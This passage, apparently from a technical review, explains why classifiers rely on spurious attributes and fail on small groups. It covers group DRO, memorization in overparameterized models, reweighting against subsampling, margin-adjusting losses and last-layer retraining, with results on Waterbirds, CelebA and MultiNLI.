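w_s = ½·(e^(−2(1 − p)t) − e^(−2pt))

At p = 0.95 and t = 100, the squared loss gives a spurious weight of about 0.00002 and a core weight of almost exactly 1, while the exponential loss still leaves a ratio of 0.37. If statistical skew were the whole explanation, training long enough with the squared loss should remove the reliance on the attribute.

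*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) argues that training relies on the attribute because it favors a large minimum margin. The paper shows that in a linear task the max-margin classifier can use the attribute even when the core feature suffices and the model is not overparameterized. A classifier that gives all examples the same margin uses only the core feature. On the four points, the margins w_c + B·w_s and w_c − B·w_s are equal only if w_s is zero. The paper therefore recommends losses that encourage equal margins.

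*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that this is not enough for neural networks. The paper trains a two-layer network on four clusters of points, using the squared loss and the cross-entropy loss, each with and without spectral decoupling. Spectral decoupling changed the boundary under cross-entropy but not under the squared loss, and networks trained with the squared loss still relied on the shortcut. The paper concludes that the preference for large margins is one cause among several. The reliance on the shortcut under the squared loss is also evidence against explanations based only on the fading gradients of cross-entropy, and fits better with a preference for features that the network learns easily.

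### When the conditions fail

The theorems on the two skews concern linear classifiers, so only experiments and analogy support applying them to neural networks. For the tasks the theorems cover, the upper bounds show that the weight on the spurious attribute vanishes without geometric skew, and that its relative importance shrinks quickly without statistical skew. Classifiers can fail on more complicated tasks for other reasons.

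Conditional independence matters because a fixed relation between the features can make the attribute useful for enlarging the margin. Nagarajan and colleagues give an example in which x_c + x_s is always 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The max-margin classifier weights both features equally, although the core feature alone determines the label. Waterbirds comes close to independence because its creators chose the backgrounds by class, but the photographs in CelebA were not arranged this way.

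Restricting the attribute to two values excludes cases where many weak cues add up to a strong one. In another experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues added a second channel to images of handwritten digits. Each pixel in this channel matched the label only 55% or 60% of the time, but the sum of hundreds of them predicted the label almost perfectly, so the training set had almost no minority examples. When they reversed these pixels at test time, the network's accuracy fell to zero. The background of a real photograph also consists of many pixels, so a single two-valued attribute may understate how much information the background gives a classifier.

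## Why models that fit every training example still fail on small groups

A large network can classify every training example correctly, including the few whose attribute conflicts with the label. Researchers call a model with this much capacity overparameterized. Its training error is zero in every group, so differences between groups appear only on new examples.

### Perfect training accuracy, poor test accuracy

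Sagawa and colleagues documented this failure in 2019 using two networks that were standard at the time, both pretrained on large datasets. They trained ResNet-50 further on two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on a text dataset, MultiNLI.

Each MultiNLI example is a pair of sentences, and the classifier must predict whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. When the second sentence contradicts the first, it often contains "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing", so these words are a spurious cue for contradiction. Three labels and the presence or absence of a negation word give six groups. The smallest, entailment with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs.

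The researchers trained each network until it fitted the training data almost perfectly:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, worst-group training accuracy | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| ERM, average test accuracy | 97.3% | 94.8% | 82.5% |
| ERM, worst-group test accuracy | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, average test accuracy | 97.4% | 94.7% | 82.0% |
| Group DRO, worst-group test accuracy | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |

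Once ERM has fitted every training example closely, group DRO has little left to improve, because the worst group's training loss is already near zero. The earlier upper bound on worst-group error also applies to loss, so on Waterbirds an average training loss of 0.0001 means an average loss of at most 0.0086 on the 56 training images of waterbirds on land.

Sagawa and colleagues write that group DRO brought no improvement for models that fit every training example. This is true on CelebA and nearly true on MultiNLI, but their results show a gain of 16.9 points in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The smallest Waterbirds group has 642 test images, so sampling error in the test set would explain only a few points of that gain. Group DRO gives the worst group extra weight until that group's loss vanishes, which may have led the network to a different solution that also fits the training data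 perfectly. Variation between training runs could also have contributed.

### Stopping the network from fitting everything

The researchers then regularized the networks, which means limiting how closely they can fit the training data. One method was a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, called an L2 penalty. They raised its strength from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The other method was early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data. These are the resulting worst-group accuracies:

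| | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

With regularization, ERM already fails on the small group during training, because the network cannot fit every example and errors in a small group add little to the average loss. If the worst group on Waterbirds under the strong penalty was waterbirds on land, the network misclassified 36 of those 56 images. Those errors account for only 0.75 percentage points of its 2.4% average training error. Group DRO does not let low loss on other groups offset high loss on the worst one, so it kept the worst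 group's training accuracy high, and that accuracy largely carried over to test images.

Average test accuracy fell by at most about three points. Under the strong penalty on Waterbirds, group DRO had the higher average, 96.6% against 95.7%. But a stronger L2 penalty did not help BERT on MultiNLI, where worst-group accuracy stayed the same or fell.

A perfect fit is not harmful in itself. Under ERM, the Waterbirds network that fitted every training image had a worst-group test accuracy of 60.0%, compared with 21.3% and 6.7% for the two regularized networks. The perfectly fitted network also had the highest worst-group accuracy of the three on CelebA. Regularization helped only when combined with an objective designed to reduce worst-group error.

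The penalty did not remove overfitting in the smallest group either. With group DRO and the strong penalty on Waterbirds, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy for the smallest group and 1.0 point below for the largest. If the smallest group was also the one with 84.6% test accuracy, the network still fitted all 56 of that group's training images.

### Larger models trained with reweighting

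An L2 penalty and early stopping limit a model of fixed size. Sagawa and colleagues instead varied the model's size in their 2020 study of overparameterization. They reweighted the training examples, dividing each example's loss by its group's share of the training data so that all four groups had the same total weight.

The CelebA models were small image networks (ResNet-10) with widths from 1 to 96. The Waterbirds models were linear classifiers trained on 1 to 10,000 random features of each image. To compute these, the features from a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18 were multiplied by a random matrix, and negative results were set to zero.

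Average test error fell as the models grew, but worst-group test error rose once they were large enough to fit every training example. The researchers also repeated the experiment with plain ERM, which gave poor worst-group errors at every size:

| Worst-group test error | Reweighting, best small model | Reweighting, models with zero training error | ERM, any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% | over 50% |
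| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best | about 44% |

The best small models did not fully fit the training data. Worst-group training error was 12.4% for the CelebA network of width 1 and 17.7% for the Waterbirds model with 90 random features. In the largest models, the smallest groups had zero training error but the highest test error.

On both datasets, the large reweighted models did about as badly as models trained without reweighting (ERM). Greater size therefore did harm by removing the benefit of reweighting, which the ERM models never had.

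The small models had lower worst-group error but higher average error. The width-1 CelebA network had an average error of 11.3%, compared with 4.6% for the best ERM network, which had width 96. A strong L2 penalty considerably lowered the worst-group error of the large reweighted models but somewhat raised their average error. Even with the penalty, a small model had the lowest worst-group error on CelebA.

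### Simulations

Real groups can differ in more than their backgrounds. To exclude such differences, Sagawa and colleagues simulated 3,000 training examples, 90% of them in majority groups. Each example had 100 core features with mean equal to the label y and variance 100, and 100 spurious features with mean equal to the spurious attribute a and variance 1. The average of the core features has mean y and standard deviation 1, so its sign is wrong 15.9% of the time. The average of the spurious features has standard deviation 0.1, so it identifies the attribute almost without error.

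Among classifiers trained on random features of these inputs, again with reweighting, the lowest worst-group error was 28.5%, from a model too small to fit all the training data. Worst-group error leveled off at around 55% in the largest models, although their average error was lower than that of the small models.

The 55% error is close to what we would expect if reweighting had no effect. Because the attribute is almost perfectly visible, minimizing average error amounts to solving the earlier rare-class problem separately for each attribute value. For each value, the rare label makes up 10% of the examples, and the best rule for average error misclassifies 53.9% of those. The match may be partly luck, since the simulated models learned from limited data.

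Several variations tested whether the spurious features were responsible:

- When the researchers set the mean of the spurious features to zero, a large model had the lowest worst-group error.
- When they reduced the majority fraction to 50%, large models had a lower worst-group error than all the small ones.
- When they made the spurious features noisier, the harm from greater size shrank. Small models came out ahead only if the core features had at least as much variance as the spurious ones.

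Raising the majority fraction also increased the worst-group error of small models, even though reweighting gave the groups equal total weight. This is probably because the total number of examples was fixed, so a higher majority fraction left fewer minority examples to learn from. Making the spurious features less noisy had little effect on the small models.

### Counting memorized examples

Sagawa and colleagues explain these results with a linear model in which memorization has an exact definition. The model adds N noise features to the earlier model, which has one core and one spurious feature with standard deviations σ_c and σ_s. The noise features are unrelated to the label and the attribute, and for each example they form a vector with a squared length of about σ_n².

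When N is large, the noise vectors of different examples are almost at right angles to each other, so adding weight along one example's noise vector changes that example's score without noticeably affecting any other. Adding α times the vector raises the score by α·σ_n² and the squared norm of the weights by α²·σ_n². Raising one example's score by m therefore adds m²/σ_n² to the squared norm.

Training on separable data leads toward the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest norm of all classifiers that give every example a score of at least 1 for its label. Reweighting the examples does not change this classifier. In Waterbirds, the largest group has 62 times as many training images as the smallest, so balancing the groups means multiplying the loss on each image in the smallest group by 62 relative to the largest. Once the scores are large, the logistic loss is close to e^(−score),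 so this has the same effect as lowering the score by log 62, or about 4.1. As training continues, the scores grow without limit and this fixed shift becomes negligible.

Suppose that the spurious feature equals the attribute exactly and the core feature has σ_c = 1. Let n be the number of training examples and n_min the number in minority groups. Two simple ways to fit all the data have very different costs:

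- A classifier that uses the attribute with a weight of 1 gives every majority example a score of 1 and every minority example a score of −1. It has to memorize each minority example by raising its score by 2, so its squared norm is 1 + 4·n_min/σ_n².
- A classifier that uses only the core feature meets the wrong sign in 15.9% of all examples. It has to raise the score of each of these by at least 1, so its squared norm is at least 0.159·n/σ_n².

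If memorization accounts for most of the norm, using the spurious attribute requires a smaller norm than using the core feature whenever the minority share is below about 4%. This threshold is too low because it leaves out examples whose core feature has the right sign but is small, which also need some memorization. Including them raises the norm required to use the core feature to about 0.46·n/σ_n² and the threshold to a minority share of about 12%. Choosing the classifier with the smaller norm is therefore nearly the same as choosing the one that memorizes fewer examples.

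The theorem extends this comparison to classifiers that combine both features. It assumes that:

- there are at least 100 minority examples, and at least 2,000 majority examples for each of them;
- σ_c² is at least 1;
- σ_s² is at most 1/(16·log(100·n_maj)), where n_maj is the number of majority examples;
- σ_n² is at most n_maj/600², which keeps memorization expensive.

If N is large enough, the max-margin classifier then has a worst-group error of at least 2/3, with high probability. Without noise features, reweighted training gives a worst-group error of 15.9% when σ_c² = 1, σ_s² = 0, there are exactly 2,000 majority examples per minority example, and data is unlimited. The error is lower because reweighting makes the attribute useless for prediction, leaving only the core feature.

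The proof starts from a classifier that uses only the spurious attribute and memorizes the minority examples. The max-margin classifier's norm can be no larger than this classifier's, so it can memorize at most one in 200 majority examples. An example counts as memorized if the noise features contribute at least 0.9 to its score. A classifier that relied mainly on the noisy core feature would have to memorize many more, so the max-margin classifier must use the attribute. The attribute indicates the wrong label for new minority examples, and memorization doesn't correct this because each new example has a new noise vector.

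The proof assumes that the majority makes up at least 99.95% of the examples, or 2,000 majority examples for each minority example. This is far more imbalance than in Waterbirds, which has 19 majority images for each minority image. Much of the requirement comes from the method of proof, which bounds the memorized share of the majority by about 8.4 times the ratio of minority to majority examples. Getting that bound below one in 200 takes nearly 1,700 majority examples per minority example. The threshold of about 12% in the simplified comparison suggests that the effect needs far less imbalance, and it appeared in simulations with nine majority examples per minority example.

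A high minority error is unsurprising when the imbalance is 2,000 to one. If σ_c = 1 and σ_s = 0, even the rule with the lowest average error misclassifies 99.7% of minority examples. The theorem is informative because it contrasts with the model without noise features, where reweighting solves the problem completely.

The explanation also requires the core feature to be noisier than the spurious one. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that a core feature could instead be accurate but complex, and leave that case to future work. If the core feature had no noise, a classifier would not have to memorize any examples, so geometric skew or simplicity bias would have to explain a failure on small groups.

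### Signs of memorization in trained networks

Real networks have no separate set of features reserved for memorizing, so researchers have to look for indirect signs of it. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), You, Dai and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ERM. For each group, they found the channels (sets of units that detect the same pattern across an image) to which the group's loss was most sensitive, then switched off the top one, two or three.

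Training accuracy changed by up to 11.96 points in the minority groups but by at most 2.15 points in the majority groups. A change of 11.96 points would correspond to 22 of the 184 landbirds on water. You et al. conclude that a few channels memorize minority examples.

You and colleagues report that accuracy on minority test images stayed relatively stable. This favors their interpretation, since a channel that stores details of particular training images should matter little for new ones. A simpler explanation is that the network was unsure about many minority images, so any disturbance would change more of its answers there, but then accuracy on minority test images should have changed as well.

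Memorization can explain only part of this network's failure, however, because it was far from fitting every training example:

| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Landbird on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |

Accuracy fell by 12 to 13 points from training to test in the minority groups and by less than 1.5 points in the majority groups, which is consistent with memorization. But the network misclassified 52% of the landbirds on water in training, compared with 64% in test. Most of the failure in that group therefore resembles that of the regularized ERM networks of 2019, which did not fit the small group's training examples.

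You et al. also tried to suppress memorization. They repeatedly switched off 0.01% of the units in a copy of the network, then trained the original to produce features similar to those of the copy. Worst-group accuracy rose by 16.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.8 points on CelebA. As they note, the method also gives hard examples more influence on the loss, so we cannot attribute the gains to reduced memorization alone.

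*FairDropout* (2025) reports a similar pattern for CelebA. Under ERM, reversing the network's prediction on a minority example required switching off fewer neurons than on other examples. Switching off the neurons most critical to minority examples also reduced worst-group accuracy less than switching off those most critical to other examples. This suggests that the network memorized some minority faces individually, using neurons that contributed little to classifying others in the group.

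### Larger models under ordinary training

Pham and colleagues tested whether developers who do not know the groups, and therefore cannot reweight, should avoid large models, as the theorem might seem to imply. They used plain ERM to train BERT and several families of image networks in a range of depths and widths. Some networks started from pretrained weights and others from random ones. They trained every network until average training accuracy was at or near 100%. The tasks were Waterbirds, MultiNLI, CelebA hair color, and a second CelebA task with lipstick as the label and earrings as the attribute.

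Larger networks did not clearly increase worst-group error in any of these experiments. For pretrained networks, the error fell steadily with size on Waterbirds and MultiNLI and stayed roughly level on both CelebA tasks. Pham and colleagues reported a reduction of about 18% on Waterbirds between ResNet-18 and the much deeper ResNet-152. Networks trained from random weights showed no clear change with size on any of the tasks.

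These findings are compatible with the 2020 experiments, mainly because the training objectives differ. Sagawa and colleagues also found that ERM gave poor worst-group error at every model size. When Pham and colleagues repeated the 2020 designs with ERM, worst-group error on Waterbirds and CelebA hair color settled near 50% for the larger models. Increasing model size raised worst-group error only with reweighting, where small models had a low worst-group error.

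The experiments also covered different ranges of model size. The 2020 experiments started with models too small to fit the training data and increased their size past the point of zero training error, where reweighting stopped working. The networks in the main ERM experiments of Pham and colleagues could all fit nearly every training example, so the comparison between ResNet-18 and ResNet-152 does not span that point.

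Finally, the two papers made their models larger in different ways. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues added random features computed from the output of the same ResNet-18. Adding more of these features makes the training images easier to separate but adds no information about the birds. A larger pretrained network may recognize birds better, which in the linear model would correspond to a less noisy core feature. Reducing σ_c from 1 to 0.5 cuts the share of examples whose core feature has the wrong sign from 15.9% to 2.3%, so a classifier that uses the core feature has much less to memorize. This could explain the improvement on Waterbirds, but neither paper tested it, and it does not explain why pretrained networks did not improve with size on CelebA.

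Pham and colleagues recommend larger pretrained models when group labels are unavailable, and their results support this for ERM. They did not train with reweighting, so their results do not show whether large pretrained models would keep their benefits under it. A developer who has group labels and wants to use a large model can regularize it strongly or discard majority examples. Discarding them leaves fewer examples that a classifier based on core features has to memorize.

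### A regression model of unregularized training

The 2020 theorem covers ERM as well as reweighting, but it provides little information about how strongly a large ERM model relies on the attribute under less extreme conditions. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, calculate this reliance for models that predict a number and minimize squared error. They replace the core feature of an input with an unrelated one, such as a truck in place of a boat on blue water, and calculate the covariance between the model's output for the altered input and the original label. The covariance is zero if the model ignores the background.

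In linear regression with more examples than weights and no penalty, the expected covariance is exactly zero when the label depends only on the core feature plus independent noise. An L2 penalty changes this, because spreading the prediction over two correlated features requires smaller weights than using one. Suppose that the core and spurious features each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and that the label equals the core feature. With unlimited data and a penalty of strength λ, the weights are

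w_c = (1 + λ − 0.81) / ((1 + λ)² − 0.81)

w_s = 0.9λ / ((1 + λ)² − 0.81)

The covariance is then 0.9·w_s:

| Penalty λ | w_c | w_s | w_s/w_c | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.07 |

A developer may still prefer some penalty because it reduces the effect of noise in a limited sample. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, when there are enough examples and the core features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the penalty with the lowest ordinary test loss lies in a range where the covariance is positive and increases with the penalty. Choosing the penalty by average performance therefore increases reliance on the spurious feature.

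They then study an overparameterized model that applies linear regression to p random nonlinear features of the input, where p is much larger than the number of examples n. For inputs with 2d entries, its predictions approach those of ordinary linear regression with the penalty

λ_eff = (2d/n)·(μ̃²/μ₁²) + 2dλ/(μ₁²·p)

Here μ₁ measures the linear part of the function that produces the random features, and μ̃ measures the nonlinear part. The first term stays positive even when the explicit penalty λ is zero. An overparameterized model can therefore behave as if it were explicitly regularized and rely on the spurious feature.

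The size of this built-in penalty depends on the nonlinear function. In simulations with d = 400 and n = 2,000, the tanh function gave an effective penalty of about 0.05 and a clearly positive covariance, while a nearly linear function gave about 0.005 and a covariance close to zero. Bombari and Mondelli also trained a two-layer neural network on colored digits and on photographs of boats and trucks, and its covariance remained substantial with almost no explicit penalty.

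The first term does not contain p, so once an unpenalized model is wide enough, adding more random features barely changes how much it relies on the spurious feature. This agrees with the flat results Pham and colleagues found for networks trained from random weights, though their networks were classifiers that learned their own features.

The covariance is also an imperfect measure of classification error. In the table, it falls from 0.25 to 0.07 as the penalty rises from 1 to 10, but only because both weights shrink. Classification errors depend only on the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight, which keeps rising. A minority example with a core feature of 0.8 and a spurious feature of −1 would be classified correctly at a penalty of 1 and incorrectly at a penalty of 10.

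## What happens to the gap when the groups are balanced

If group imbalance and spurious correlation cause the gap between worst-group and average error, removing them from the training data should close it. A developer who knows the attribute of every training example can do this by reweighting the loss or by subsampling the groups to equal size. For a model large enough to fit every training example, the two methods can produce very different classifiers.

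### Why the effect of reweighting fades

Sagawa and colleagues (2020) noted that reweighting does not change the max-margin classifier, which training approaches when a linear model can separate the data.

The exponential loss shows why. Write the model's weights as a direction of length 1 multiplied by a size R, and let m_i be the score that the direction alone gives example i in favor of its label. If c_i is the factor that multiplies the example's loss, the total loss is

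Σ_i c_i·e^(−R·m_i)

Training makes R grow without limit. If example 1 is farther from the boundary than example 2, then m₁ is larger than m₂, and the ratio of their losses, (c₁/c₂)·e^(−R(m₁ − m₂)), goes to zero as R grows, however large c₁ is. Almost all of the loss eventually comes from the examples nearest the boundary, so the loss is lowest when the boundary is as far from them as possible.

For instance, take one majority example at x = −1 with the label −1 and one minority example at x = +1 with the label +1. The minority example's loss counts 62 times as much, the ratio between the largest and smallest groups in Waterbirds. For a classifier with the score w·x + b, the loss at a given w is lowest when b = ½·log 62, or about 2.06. The boundary is then at −2.06/w:

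| w | Boundary with reweighting | Boundary without reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.21 | 0 |
| 100 | −0.02 | 0 |

Reweighting moves the boundary away from the minority example, but the shift shrinks as w grows. Early stopping and a strong L2 penalty preserve the shift by keeping w small.

Subsampling works differently because it can remove the examples nearest the boundary, which changes the max-margin classifier. In the earlier example of geometric skew, the classifier misclassified new minority examples with a core feature below 0.4. If the hardest majority example left after subsampling had a core feature of 0.9 instead of 0.2, that threshold would fall to about 0.05.

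### Discarding 97% of CelebA

Sagawa and colleagues kept every image in the smallest group and an equal number of randomly chosen images from each of the others. This left 5,548 of CelebA's 162,770 training images (3.4%) and 224 of the 4,795 in Waterbirds. They then trained models of different sizes on the remaining images with the ordinary average loss. Larger models now had both lower average error and lower worst-group error. The results for CelebA, with the earlier ones for comparison, were:

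| Training | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|
| ERM on all images, best average | 4.6% | over 50% |
| Reweighting on all images, small network | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Subsampling, large network | 11.1% | 15.1% |

The gap fell from more than 45 points with ERM to 4 points with subsampling. Removing 97% of the images would normally make a classifier worse, so this is strong evidence that the composition of the training data causes most of the gap. The result also fits the memorization theorem.

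On CelebA, subsampling also raises the share of blond faces from 15% to 50%, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the correlation from that of class imbalance. But class imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because subsampling still reversed the effect of model size on worst-group error in the simulated data, where classes and attribute values were equally common from the start.

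### How extra majority examples tilt the boundary

Chaudhuri and colleagues showed earlier that, under class imbalance, the larger class shifts the max-margin boundary toward the smaller one. With four groups, extra majority examples tilt the boundary instead. In their model, the groups have the same round distribution, centered at ±μ on the core feature and ±ψ on the spurious feature.

In a simplified picture, the training examples of each group form a disc, with radius R_maj for the majority groups and R_min for the minority groups. The two groups of a class have centers 2ψ apart. If R_maj is at least R_min + 2ψ, the majority disc contains the minority disc, so the max-margin classifier is the same as it would be without the minority examples. Its spurious weight is ψ/μ times its core weight.

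Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that the classifier approaches this one as the majority grows, under a condition of the same form. They also prove that for a uniform distribution, which has no tails, the classifier approaches one that uses only the core feature, so subsampling brings no benefit.

The discs also show what happens between these extremes. If the weights have a total length of 1, the spurious weight is

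w_s = (R_maj − R_min) / 2ψ

until it reaches the value for a classifier trained without minority examples. Subsampling makes the radii equal on average, which removes the spurious weight.

This theory explains the direction of the effect better than its size. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, μ = 4 and ψ = 2, and the groups have 1,057 and 56 examples, like the waterbirds on water and on land. The average radii are about 3.26 and 2.29, so the spurious weight is about 0.24. That raises the minority error, but only from about 0.003% to 0.03%. With just two features, the training data are separable only if the classes are so far apart that errors are rare. Real networks can separate noisier classes by memorizing examples, so their errors can be much larger.

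Chaudhuri and colleagues also plotted the strongest features of a network trained on Waterbirds and found that the groups do have tails. They conclude that the effect might contribute to the success of subsampling.

### Larger margins for minority examples

Changing the loss can also balance the groups' influence without discarding data. Behnia and colleagues study the vector-scaling loss, an existing modification of the logistic loss with three settings for each group g:

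ω_g·log(1 + e^(−Δ_g·y·f(x) + ι_g))

Here ω_g is an ordinary weight, ι_g is an additive adjustment to the score, and Δ_g is a multiplicative one. Once an example has a large score for its correct label, its loss is close to ω_g·e^(ι_g)·e^(−Δ_g·y·f(x)). ι_g therefore acts as another weight, and its effect fades in the same way as that of ω_g.

The multiplicative term keeps its effect because it changes the scores the model is trained to reach. In the limit, a linear model approaches the smallest weights that give each training example a score of at least 1/Δ_g for its label. If Δ_g is proportional to the group's share and 95% of the examples are in the majority, the minimum score is 19 times as large for minority examples as for majority ones.

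Behnia and colleagues analyze this loss in a Gaussian model with a core part of mean y·μ_c, a spurious part of mean a·μ_s, and independent noise of variance 1 in each of d dimensions. When d is very large, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly orthogonal. The trained weights are then close to a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label and its required score.

Suppose there are 190 majority and 10 minority examples. After we multiply each example by its label, it contributes +μ_c to the core weights. Majority examples also contribute +μ_s to the spurious weights, while minority examples contribute −μ_s. If every example has the same required score, the contributions total 200μ_c for the core weights and 180μ_s for the spurious weights. If each minority example counts 19 times, the totals become 380μ_c and zero.

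The errors can be worked out approximately for a million dimensions, with ‖μ_c‖² = ‖μ_s‖² = 250:

| Required scores | Majority error | Minority error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | almost 0% | 36% | 1.8% |
| 19 times larger for the minority | 8% | 6% | 8% |

The adjustment almost eliminates the gap but more than quadruples the average error. The classifier now depends heavily on ten minority examples, including their noise, and this affects every group.

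Behnia and colleagues prove a general upper bound. Let S = ‖μ_c‖² + ‖μ_s‖² be the total strength of the two signals. With probability at least 1 − δ,

worst-group error ≤ Φ(−c·S/√d)

where c is an unspecified constant. The bound does not depend on how imbalanced the groups are, but it has several conditions:

- The core signal must be at least as strong as the spurious one, so ‖μ_c‖ ≥ ‖μ_s‖.
- ‖μ_c‖² must be at least a constant times log(n/δ), where n is the number of training examples.
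- The dimension d must be at least a constant times n·S and a constant times n²·log(n/δ).
- Each Δ_g must be within a factor of two of the group's share, and ω_g·e^(ι_g) must be proportional to 1/Δ_g².

The theorem also assumes an exponential version of the loss, small training steps and weights that start at zero. The condition on dimension is hard to meet, since n² alone is about 23 million for the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, while the last layer of a ResNet-50 receives 2,048 features. Behnia and colleagues believe this condition comes from their method of proof and could be relaxed.

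If every Δ_g is 1, only weights and additive adjustments remain. Behnia and colleagues prove that the worst-group error is then at least

Φ(−c·S·√(n/d)·[1/τ + (‖μ_c‖² − ‖μ_s‖²)/S + c₁·√(log(n/δ)/S)])

where τ is the number of majority examples for each minority example and c₁ is another constant. No choice of ω_g or ι_g changes this bound. When the signals are equally strong, the middle term in the brackets is zero, and a large imbalance makes 1/τ small. The error can then stay high as the dimension grows, while the multiplicative adjustment reduces it toward zero. In a simulation with 200 examples and equally strong signals, the worst-group error did not fall with dimension under the additive adjustment, but it became very small under the multiplicative one.

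### Balancing the classes alone

Balancing the classes requires only the labels, while balancing the groups also requires the attribute of every training example. Class balancing tests a narrower explanation of the gap, because it removes class imbalance but leaves the correlation between label and attribute in place. Multiplying both group counts in a class by the same factor doesn't change the odds ratio between label and attribute.

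Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared the two kinds of balancing on four datasets. Besides Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, they used CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which the label is whether a comment is toxic and the attribute is whether it mentions a demographic group. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 combinations of training settings, repeated each five times, and chose the combination with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. The worst-group test accuracies were:

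| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Class reweighting | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Class subsampling | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Group reweighting | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Group subsampling | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |

On average, class reweighting achieved a little over half the improvement of group reweighting. On CivilComments it accounted for 6.2 of the 10.7 points, so class imbalance appears to cause a substantial part of the gap there. On CelebA and Waterbirds, the differences between ERM and class reweighting are within the variation between runs.

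Class subsampling did worse than ERM on average, probably because it also discards members of small groups. In Waterbirds, cutting the landbirds down to the number of waterbirds keeps only about 56 of the 184 landbirds shown against water. The results also vary considerably by chance. In MultiNLI, the three classes are almost equal, so class subsampling removes only 309 of 206,175 examples, yet its accuracy was 2.7 points lower than ERM's.

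Choosing the model version by worst-group accuracy helped more than balancing did. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average validation accuracy instead, the mean worst-group accuracy of ERM fell by 15.6 points, about three times the gain from group subsampling. The ERM results in the table therefore already benefit from knowledge of the groups.

Idrissi and colleagues also tested whether the effect of reweighting depends on regularization, as the theory of linear models predicts. When they considered only networks trained with a weak L2 penalty and no early stopping, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for group reweighting but only 1.5 points for group subsampling.

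Full balancing was not always the best use of group labels. On MultiNLI, group DRO reached 78.0%, more than eight points above either form of group balancing. Negation words appear in only 7% of the training pairs, so a network must learn other cues too. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing discards too much useful data to remove such a mild correlation. Group subsampling keeps only about 4% of the pairs.

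### Retraining only the last layer

Retraining only the last layer on balanced data can show whether the earlier layers have already learned the core feature, as in the experiments of Qiu and colleagues. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed this method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), in 2022. They trained a network with ERM, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer on a small dataset with balanced groups.

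Chaudhuri and colleagues repeated this with a ResNet-50. They also tried it with only four combinations of features, chosen because they account for about 99% of the variation between images:

| Dataset and features | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Balanced last layer, average | Balanced last layer, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, all features | 89% | 63% | 93% | 88% |
| Waterbirds, four combinations | 88% | 66% | 94% | 89% |
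| CelebA, all features | 95% | 36% | 91% | 83% |
| CelebA, four combinations | 95% | 40% | 90% | 83% |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 23 to 47 points without any change to the earlier layers. Most of the gap in these networks therefore came from how the last layer combined the features. Since even four combinations were enough, the information about the label was among the strongest signals in the network.

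Last-layer retraining works less well when balanced data are scarce. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested it on training sets of 800 images with only eight in each minority group, so the balanced set for DFR had 32 images. They trained ResNet-18 networks from random weights, which makes the task harder than in most earlier experiments.

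One of their datasets, Squares, consists of artificial images in which the label is the brightness of a small square and the attribute is the brightness of the background. Another, Follicles, has microscope images of ovarian follicles, with the stage of development as the label and size as the attribute. It is larger, with 93 training images in its smallest group. For CelebA, they made a symmetric version with two minority groups and an asymmetric one in which only blond men were rare. These are some of the worst-group accuracies:

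| Dataset | ERM | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| CelebA hair color, symmetric | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| CelebA hair color, asymmetric | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.0% | 67.9% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses an image generator to alter training images until the network's prediction changes. A second network, standing in for a human expert, checks whether the true class has also changed. If it has not, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. Many of these new images belong to minority groups.

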